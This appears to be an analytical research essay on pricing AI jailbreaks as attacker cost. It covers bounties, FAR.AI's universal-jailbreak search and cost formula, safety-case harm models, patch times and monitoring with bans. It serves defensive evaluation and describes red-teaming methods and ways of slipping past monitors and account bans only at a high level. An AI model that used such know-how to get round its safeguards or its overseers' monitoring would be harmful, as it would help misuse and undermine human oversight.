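In Schechter's method, a company first offers to buy a working exploit for a rival's product. If someone sells one for $5,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $5,000. The company then offers a reward for every new flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. If nobody reports a flaw for $20,000, finding the next one probably costs more than that. The company can now claim that its product is harder to break than the rival's, at least until the rival repairs the flaw.

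A high reward could force the company to overpay for many easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. A tester who can find a flaw for $3,000 can't safely wait for the reward to reach $10,000, because someone who can find one for $4,000 would sell first. The price of the most recent sale is therefore an estimate of the cost of finding a flaw.

This market needs to be open to anyone and to pay for every flaw, not just the first. A trusted third party must confirm that a sale took place at the stated price, without revealing the flaw to the rival, and a contract must stop the seller from selling the flaw again.

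The upper limit also depends on sellers not caring who buys. This assumption is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, since many researchers who would sell a developer a way around its bioweapons safeguards would refuse to sell it to a terrorist at any price. A criminal might therefore have to pay much more than the developer did.

### AI bug bounties as price signals

Some AI developers already pay for jailbreaks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. Google's programme for reporting abuse excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. A later essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, puts Anthropic's top reward at $35,000.

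OpenAI has also raised its offers. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that unlocked all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to unlock them all with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for a prompt that unlocked five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme.

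OpenAI might have paid more because jailbreaks had become harder to find, because misuse of a newer model would do more harm, or because it wanted more people to take part. A reward shows what the buyer is willing to pay for a jailbreak, which is different from what it costs to find one.

An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence that jailbreaks are expensive to find if only the first finder gets paid. Suppose ten equally skilled teams compete for $25,000. Each has at most a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected winnings are at most $2,500. A team that could find a jailbreak for $5,000 would lose money on average by entering, even though the reward is five times that cost.

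A bounty can also understate the price of finding a jailbreak, because some people take part for reasons other than money. If someone had won the $15,000 reward in Anthropic's early classifier bounty, it would have come to about $5 for each of the 3,000 hours participants spent. Hiring those people would cost a criminal far more.

Outsiders can also see the rewards offered for jailbreaks, but they rarely see actual sales. OpenAI selects bounty participants by application, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that the company's GPT-5.5 biology bounty required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If a reward goes unclaimed, outsiders can't tell whether that is because the system is strong or because few suitable people have tried.

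Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot whose operators sell subscriptions to cybercriminals and publish their prices. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The subscription price doesn't show what the jailbreak cost to find, because the seller can spread that cost over all its customers.

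### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI avoided these problems by paying for the search and recording what it spent. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard* how they tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June and July 2026.

The study used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests ask for technical information that has little legitimate use, without stating why the user wants it. The other half state a harmful purpose. Two outside experts rated each technical request, and they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge can also be used in industry or teaching.

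The researchers also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No system answered any request that stated a harmful purpose.

The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They call each combination a variant, or a candidate when they test whether it works. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per system, so they used a three-stage filter.

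| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

A candidate passes or fails separately for each system and domain. If it passes the third stage, it counts as a universal jailbreak in that domain. The first stage takes only 60,000 attempts per system and should discard few good candidates. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance.

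A language model judges each response on compliance, relevance and coverage of a checklist of harmful details. A response must pass all three tests to count as a success. In a first comparison on 600 responses that FAR.AI's own red-teamers had labelled, this judge wrongly accepted 2.9% of failures and missed 28.5% of successes. After reviewers rechecked the responses on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, those rates fell to 2.3% and 23.6%. The reviewers did not recheck responses on which the two agreed, so any mistakes that both had made would have gone uncorrected.

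Because the judge misses some successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If the judge's error rates were the same for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. That figure is probably too high, because the miss rate depends on the mix of responses in the sample. About 28% of the Grok 4.3 and Gemini responses that the judge rejected were real successes. If the same share applied to the rejected responses from a jailbreak that scored 75%, its true success rate would be about 80%.

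Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between systems, but they have little evidence of this for strong systems, where it matters most. Their sample included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the review found no successful jailbreaks among them, so nobody knows what share of successes the judge would miss on a strong system.

### Prices for the four systems

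The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent an average of about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search of Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or $3.70 and $5.00 per candidate. The price per working jailbreak therefore differed mostly because 6.3% of candidates worked on Grok and only 1.8% on Gemini. Allowing for chance in those rates, the 95% intervals for this price are roughly $46 to $74 for Grok and $177 to $439 for Gemini. These don't overlap, so Grok was almost certainly cheaper to break with this toolkit.

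The red-teamer's 500 candidates worked far more often. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 were on Gemini, but none was universal on the other two systems.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. But the technical report counts a jailbreak towards that figure even if it is universal in only one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

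Developers have worked on safeguards for longer in biology than in any other domain, as FAR.AI head Adam Gleave points out in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Even without a jailbreak, Grok's and Gemini's services blocked most of the biology requests before the model could answer. Gemini's service blocked almost none of the requests in other domains. The weak results outside biology seem to reflect where these companies chose to put their filters more than what they could build.

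A newer version of a model is not always more robust. The red-teamer's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but no later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer systems, but it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which doesn't convert into a price. On its chemical misuse tests, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

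### How the cost formula works

Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks gives the average cost of each, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first. Their hypothetical attacker tries candidates in random order, testing each on eight requests and keeping those that work on at least four. The attacker then tests each of these thoroughly and stops at the first one that passes.

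With some of the symbols simplified, their formula is

price = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V/W) × D.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen. The term in brackets is the expected number of attempts per candidate, since every candidate gets eight and those that pass get 95 more.

The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. It is the number of attempts needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger:

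[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6.

V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number the attacker can expect to work. To calculate W, the researchers multiply each candidate's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing the full test, then add up the results. They reduce success rates below 90% before calculating the chance of passing the full test. That chance is about 1% for a candidate that worked on 70% of requests, about 37% for one that worked on 75%, and about 97% for one that worked on 80%. V/W is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through to find one that works.

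D is a correction for near-duplicates. The researchers measure how alike two candidates are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, after leaving out techniques common to every candidate. If m candidates work equally well and each pair has similarity r, the correction is

D = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 of 1,000 candidates work. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per candidate, which costs about $1.28, and goes through 50 candidates to find one that works, for a total of about $64. If the working candidates have a similarity of 0.1, D is 2.9 and the price rises to $185.

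That last step is hard to justify. Someone who draws candidates at random from this pool has a 2% chance of picking a working one and would spend about $64 on average, whether the 20 are near-copies or completely different. Duplication matters to the developer, because one repair might block all 20 if they share a weakness. The correction therefore mixes the attacker's cost with the ease of repair in a single figure.

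The formula gives these prices:

| System | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

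The two methods rank the systems in the same order but rank domains differently. The announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. Under the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. The cyber jailbreaks may have been more alike, or the attempts may have cost more. Either way, a company worried about one kind of misuse should not rely on just one of these figures.

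### The bound when no candidate works

If no candidate works, W is close to zero and the formula's price becomes infinite. FAR.AI instead reports a lower limit, marking the price as right-censored. The reasoning is the same as for hours of bounty work without a break, with candidates in place of hours. If each random candidate works with probability p, the chance that none of n candidates works is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

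p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no successes in 1,000 tries, p is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. An attacker who draws candidates from the same pool should therefore expect to try at least 334 of them. This amounts to replacing W with 3 in the formula.

A limit of 0.3% still allows for as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks, because the pool has more than 100 million possible variants. It is also weak evidence about attackers who choose candidates well, since on Gemini the red-teamer's candidates worked about 26 times as often as random ones.

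The lower limit applies to average spending, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker "will have to spend", with 95% confidence. If p were 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find a working candidate within the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost.

The conversion into dollars is more doubtful. Every empty cell in the table has the same limit of $14,200, although attempts on different systems cost different amounts. The limit also hardly changes with the size of the screen. It is $14,200 whether the attacker screens with eight attempts or skips the screen and gives every candidate the full 103. According to the formula, this can happen only if nearly every candidate passes the screen, but on a system that no candidate broke, one would expect nearly all of them to fail it.

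If almost every candidate failed the screen, the attacker would make about eight attempts on each, and the limit would fall to roughly $1,100. That is still higher than any of the formula's prices for Grok or Gemini, so the systems would stay in the same order. But the gap between the strong and weak systems would no longer have to exceed a hundredfold, and could be as small as twofold for Gemini's cyber safeguards and elevenfold for Grok's chemical ones.

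### How far the price depends on the settings

Timm and colleagues recalculated the prices while changing one setting at a time. The size of the screen had the largest effect. The table shows the median price across the five domains.

| Attempts in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the standard setting) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

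An attacker who uses no screen wastes money testing bad candidates thoroughly, but a very large screen becomes the main expense. Grok was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini at every setting, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always cost more than both. Gemini's price was 2.3 to 3.6 times Grok's in these tests, so the ratio is much steadier than either price.

Prices also rise roughly in proportion to the number of attempts in the full test, which the researchers varied from 21 to 441. The absolute figures therefore depend heavily on how sure the attacker wants to be that a jailbreak works. An attacker who settles for one that seems to work after ten tries would pay much less than an attacker who insists on 103.

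When the researchers raised the threshold for a universal jailbreak, the price of finding one fell, even though more reliable jailbreaks are rarer. The formula requires 142 attempts to confirm a success rate of 60% but only 25 to confirm one of 90%, and this saving outweighs the added rarity. The price therefore partly measures the cost of confirming a jailbreak's success rate.

The analysis supports the ranking of the systems against this pool of candidates. The researchers kept the techniques and the judge fixed, so the analysis does not test whether the ranking would hold if either changed.

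### Costs that the price leaves out

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the strongest systems, but running them across so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. So for a well-defended system, the limit applies to a method that a serious attacker would probably not use.

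None of FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates was a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, yet UK AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests and UK AISI had special access. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the experts' work would cost $600. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Three 40-hour weeks at the same wage would cost $12,000, still below FAR.AI's limit.

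The prices include payments for using the models, but not the red-teamer's time or the work of building the toolkit, the judge and the checklists. Gleave's team could run another search for a few hundred dollars, but a novice would first have to build something similar or find a simpler way to recognise a good answer. According to the announcement, the techniques themselves are easy to find online, and the figures measure difficulty, "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

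The cost estimate also leaves out account bans, even though a search of this kind sends a provider tens of thousands of dangerous requests. If an attacker loses an account every B attempts on average, and a new account costs A dollars, each attempt costs A/B dollars more. FAR.AI's random search of Grok cost at most nine cents per attempt. Losing a $50 account every 100 attempts would add 50 cents per attempt, making the search more than six times as expensive.

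Bans probably add much less than this now. Gleave says that resellers make it cheap to replace an account, and that people in China easily get Claude accounts even though Anthropic blocks users there. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise A without forcing honest users to prove their identity.

All the tests used ordinary exchanges of messages, with at most a few scripted follow-up questions. The models could not use tools or carry out long tasks as agents. This is a serious gap for cyberattacks, because a jailbreak that lasts through a long attack could cost much more to find. The judge also didn't check whether answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks FAR.AI counted may have produced poor instructions.

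The price also doesn't reflect how safeguards affect honest users. The leaderboard doesn't test harmless requests, so a system could raise its price by refusing more requests of every kind. Fable 5's service blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model could answer, but Gleave found that the service also treated a question about sake fermentation as a biology risk and passed it to an older model.

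### Two systems at the ceiling

FAR.AI's prices separate Grok from Gemini, which its pass-or-fail results could not do, so they rank the systems in five of the six pairs. They don't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, the two systems a cautious buyer would most want to compare.

Both have the same price, "over $14,200", because both withstood the same pool of candidate jailbreaks. Unlimited expert attack produces a floor effect because it breaks every system. FAR.AI's attackers used a fixed set of techniques, so their test has a ceiling effect instead and can't distinguish between systems that withstand all of them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached the ceiling, as did all four of the main systems in biology.

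Systems with the same limits can have different protections. When harmful requests came without a jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked them in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but fewer than one in five of the others, leaving the model itself to refuse the rest. The two systems might respond very differently to a new technique aimed at filters.

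Testing more random candidates would be an expensive way to distinguish the two systems. The upper limit on p is 3/n, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many candidates, and the tests might still find no universal jailbreak for either system. Publishing how close the failed candidates came would add almost nothing to the cost. If the best of them worked on 40% of cyber requests for one system and 5% for the other, readers would have some evidence that the systems differ.

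Adaptive attacks would make the test harder, but each attack would cost more. Another option is Schechter's rising reward, in which a neutral organisation would offer anyone the same reward for a universal jailbreak of either system and raise it until somebody sold one. OpenAI's increase of its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 resembles one step in such a process, but outsiders would learn the price only if the company announced when someone collected the reward.

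## From attacker cost to expected harm

Whether $14,000 is a high price for a jailbreak depends on who is paying. To estimate harm from a robustness score, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to misuse the system, how much they would spend, how much the system would help them, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

### The chain from cost to harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI for every kind of attack, then add up the differences. To include safeguards, the calculation needs a term for the cost of getting past them. For one group of similar attackers, the extra harm per year is then

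H(c) = N × F(c) × Δp × D.

N is the number of people in the group who would try to use the system for harm in a year. F(c) is the share of them who can and will bear the cost c before they give up or the provider catches them. Δp is how much the system's help raises their chance of success compared with their best alternative. D is the average harm from a success, in deaths or dollars. Adding H(c) over all groups gives the total.

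Most measures of robustness affect this formula only through c. Degraded answers reduce Δp, but no jailbreak test can measure N or D. Some risk models leave out safeguards. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers already have access to the AI's abilities, which amounts to setting F(c) to 1.

The other terms are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and effects of access restrictions. They consider the evidence strongest for the total harm from cybercrime and weakest for how well restrictions on a model's release work. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

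### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In May 2025, UK AISI presented one for misuse safeguards, written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and others. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces it as one way to decide which measurements should count in a release decision and what threshold they should meet.

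*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than some threshold T of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each attempt takes more than two weeks of work.

Experts first write a representative set of the harmful requests such an attacker would make. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The result for each red-teamer is a curve of answers obtained against time spent. The developer combines and extends these curves to estimate E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

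The next step is to work out how much this delay matters. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests, and by then has some chance of success, p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers to reach a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, it takes 50 days, and many novices will have given up by then.

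The risk with the protected assistant is therefore an average over how long attackers persist:

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm per success, and f_T is the distribution of the time attackers will invest. The same calculation with p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, gives the existing risk, R_none. (The paper's equation for R_none has p_pre instead, apparently by mistake.) The developer compares R_post − R_none with T.

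| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, a | expert judgement |
| Harm per success, D | expert judgement |
| Time attackers will invest, f_T | expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant, p_none | expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model, p_pre | expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Requests per day, Q | expert judgement, using capability tests |
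| Time to evade safeguards, E(r) | red-team measurements, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | a separate red-team test, plus judgement about illegal methods |

Only the last two inputs come from tests of the safeguards. If the true number of attempts is ten times the experts' estimate, the true risk is also ten times what they estimated. However, a and D cancel if the developer asks only what share of the added risk the safeguards remove. A claim that safeguards remove 90% of the added risk is therefore easier to support than a claim that they leave three expected deaths a year. It still depends on guesses about attackers' patience. But the developer needs the second kind of claim to compare the risk with a threshold.

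Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false and propose erring on the side of caution. For example, the red-teamers should be more skilled than a typical novice, earn money for succeeding and own no shares in the developer. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

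### An invented example with three groups of attackers

The leaderboard's prices can illustrate the chain. A universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,000 for the strongest systems. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three groups would misuse a system for cybercrime.

| Group | People trying per year (N) | Median budget for a jailbreak | Added chance of success (Δp) | Harm per success (D) |
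|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 10,000 | $50 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Small criminal groups | 100 | $5,000 | 2% | $10 million |
| Well-funded organisations | 5 | $1 million | 5% | $100 million |

(For the last two groups, N counts groups and organisations instead of people.)

Suppose also that budgets vary within each group, so that the share willing to pay c is

F(c) = 1 / (1 + c/m),

where m is the group's median budget. Half the group would pay m, and fewer would pay more. For casual attackers, F is about 46% at $58 and 0.4% at $14,000.

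| Group | Would pay $58 | Would pay $14,000 | Yearly harm at $58 | Yearly harm at $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 46% | 0.4% | $4.6 million | $0.04 million |
| Small criminal groups | 99% | 26% | $19.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Well-funded organisations | nearly 100% | 99% | $25.0 million | $24.7 million |
| Total | | | $49.4 million | $30.0 million |

The price rises about 240-fold, and total harm falls by 39%. Harm from casual attackers falls by 99% and from small groups by 73%, but harm from well-funded organisations falls by only about 1%.

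That 39% depends heavily on how much the system helps well-funded organisations, which no red team can measure. These organisations may already employ experts, in which case the system would help them less. If it raised their chance of success by 0.5 percentage points instead of 5, the same rise in price would cut the total harm by 71%.

Raising the price of a jailbreak stops the most attackers when the price moves through the range that many of them can just afford. In this example, an increase from $58 to $500 would stop few of the small groups, while an increase from $1,000 to $14,000 would stop most of them. The novices in the safety case have up to $30,000, so some of them could afford a $14,000 jailbreak.

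### Shared jailbreaks and time to patch

The example assumes that every attacker pays for a separate jailbreak, but a published one costs everyone else almost nothing until the provider blocks it. If a public jailbreak works for a share u of the year, and all attackers hear about it, the expected harm becomes

(1 − u) × H(c) + u × H(0).

In the invented example, H(0) is $55 million. Suppose somebody publishes a new jailbreak every month for the system that costs $14,000 to break. If the provider blocks each one within a day, the yearly harm rises from $30.0 million to $30.8 million. If blocking takes a week, the harm is $35.7 million. If it takes a month, some public jailbreak always works, and the harm reaches $55 million. That is more than the harm from a system that costs $58 to break but whose jailbreaks stay private.

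Prices, expert hours and computing power measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, so they miss this effect. Testing a model against a library of public jailbreaks captures part of it by showing which ones still work. How long the provider takes to patch a jailbreak captures the rest, but outsiders rarely learn this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish the patch time for each model, along with the frequency and severity of reported jailbreaks.

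A provider has to learn about a jailbreak before it can patch it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. A researcher who can't report a jailbreak, or earns nothing for doing so, has more reason to publish or sell it.

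A patch may also block less than it seems to. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions. The underlying techniques still worked in new forms. The measured time to patch should therefore end only when close variants have also stopped working.

The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The developer assumes that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so each jailbreak yields little before it stops working. A red-teamer could use a new jailbreak on the whole list of requests at once, which would make the system look weaker than it is. In the test, the developer therefore patches after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The three-answer limit is plausible for someone who has to try each answer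 in a laboratory before knowing what to ask next. It is less plausible if an attacker can predict the questions, ask them all in one evening and save the answers.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would stay below the threshold. The researchers note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

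Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, accounts for both how easily a jailbreak can be shared and how long it takes to patch. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets zero. Reviewers can also raise the level if no quick fix exists. The scale can only be applied to jailbreaks that the developer knows about.

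### Moving to a weaker system

An attacker who can't break one system can try another. If two equally helpful systems cost $58 and $14,000 to break, a sensible attacker will choose the cheaper one, so making the other even harder to break prevents almost no harm. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could shop around like this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

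The subtitle is right only if the weakest model is as useful to the attacker as the strongest. In the invented example, suppose a free model with no safeguards provides half as much help as the protected system. Attackers can then get half of Δp without paying, so the protected system's safeguards affect only the other half. Raising the cost of jailbreaking it from $58 to $14,000 would prevent $9.7 million of harm a year instead of $19.4 million.

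Anthropic similarly argued that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as the Fable 5 jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and Δp was close to zero.

Anthropic's severity scale follows the same reasoning. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, would have rated high. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

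Judging each system against its rivals can also make them all look acceptable. If two equally capable systems both cost $58 to break, neither adds any risk as long as the other is available, yet fixing both would prevent a lot of harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies recognise this dependence. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, states that its safeguards protect society only if other developers provide similar ones. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum standards, which would raise the cost of the attacker's cheapest option.

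An attack success rate or breaking time for a single system doesn't account for substitution, where an attacker switches to another system. A leaderboard that compares several systems on the same kind of harm accounts for it better, if someone also measures how much each jailbroken system helps the attacker. The comparison should include open-weight models because their safeguards are so easy to remove.

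### Monitoring and bans as costs

A provider can also let some harmful requests through and catch the person making them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were leading models, argues that this could work even if the models remain easy to jailbreak. Users of a model with advanced biology knowledge would have to show a passport or similar identification. Several AI monitors would check their messages, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

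The monitors wouldn't need to be very reliable. If a biological attack takes 100 requests and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the user, the chance of catching the user before the end is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Redwood Research raises the objection that if more than 200 people tried, one might succeed by luck. If monitors caught 5% of requests, the chance that at least one of 200 people would complete all 100 requests without being caught is about 70%. If they caught 10%, it would be about 0.5%. The essay's answer is that the provider would respond to what the monitors find, shutting down access or making the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into users of the model.

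The calculation holds only if each request has an independent chance of being caught. A technique that hides one request from the monitors may hide the next 99 too. If one attacker in ten had such a technique, about 10% of attackers would escape however many requests they made. According to the essay, combining different monitors should make this hard, especially since attackers would have few chances to practise before a ban. That is reasonable but needs testing, and the essay proposes that red teams try to make about 50 varied requests without getting caught.

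In the safety case, a ban counts as lost time. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned but lets them continue, because real bans would slow the test and make the results erratic. It then adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures by trying to get past the identity checks. If a red-teamer worked for 20 hours and would have lost four accounts, and each replacement took 15 hours, the recorded time would be 80 hours.

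Counting only time leaves out the fear of prosecution, which may reduce N by stopping people from trying. It also makes the result depend on the quality of the identity checks. In biology, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their scientists, along with monitoring users and penalizing misuse or careless supervision.

Expert hours account for bans if testers add the time lost to them. A count of requests shows how many chances the provider had to notice the attacker. Measures of success over repeated attempts and the leaderboard's prices can both leave out bans.

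### Harms that need many answers and harms that need few

Monitoring works best against attackers who have to make many requests. With a 5% chance of detection per request, a provider would catch 99.4% of attackers who need to make 100 requests, 79% of those who need 30, 40% of those who need 10, and 5% of those who need one.

Redwood Research assumes that novices would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, because they would keep getting stuck. It acknowledges that a model might instead help by occasionally giving a very good idea or pointing to an ideal source, in which case one to 30 answers would be dangerous. Redwood considers this less likely but says the disagreement might be decisive.

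It treats cybercrime differently, because thousands of people already work as paid hackers and AI mainly makes their labour cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful cyber requests below about 100,000. A provider could then tolerate many successful jailbreaks, although a single answer might do great damage if it revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by letting reviewers raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it produced a single very dangerous output.

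The number of answers an attacker needs determines which measure to use. For a harm that takes one answer, success over repeated attempts is the right measure, because one successful try is enough. That measure overstates the danger of a harm that takes 100 answers, unless the same jailbreak works for all of them. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure there, but it doesn't account for an attacker who needs only one narrow answer. The safety case's E(r) covers both cases, because the developer can read off the time an attacker needs for one request or for 100.

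Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. The safeguards do little to delay an attacker who needs only a few requests, and that attacker may finish before the developer can respond.

### Whether any break is disqualifying

Some critics of cost-based measures hold that any jailbreak should rule out a system that could help to cause a catastrophe. US officials came close to this position during the dispute over Fable 5. The National Security Agency had concluded that users could get past the safeguards on the model's cyber, chemical and biological abilities. According to 张's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, officials said in June 2026 that Anthropic had to fix the flaw before releasing the model again and should stop arguing that the government had exaggerated the risk. They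 also wanted Anthropic to look for jailbreaks in all its leading models and report them.

Requiring a developer to fix a known flaw is less demanding than requiring a system with no flaws. The article reports that independent security experts increasingly doubt that anyone could build a flawless system. Anthropic agrees that full robustness is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks costly, to find the serious ones before criminals do, and to have further defences in place when a jailbreak succeeds.

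The critics can make a good case with their opponents' arithmetic. Suppose that an unprotected model would lead to one extra biological attack every ten years, and each attack would kill 100,000 people. (These numbers are also invented.) That is 10,000 expected deaths a year. To reduce expected deaths to ten a year, safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of the attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts by people like the real attackers, all unsuccessful. Anthropic's early classifier bounty had 183 active participants. So for the worst harms, a developer could be unable to prove that its safeguards are good enough even if they are.

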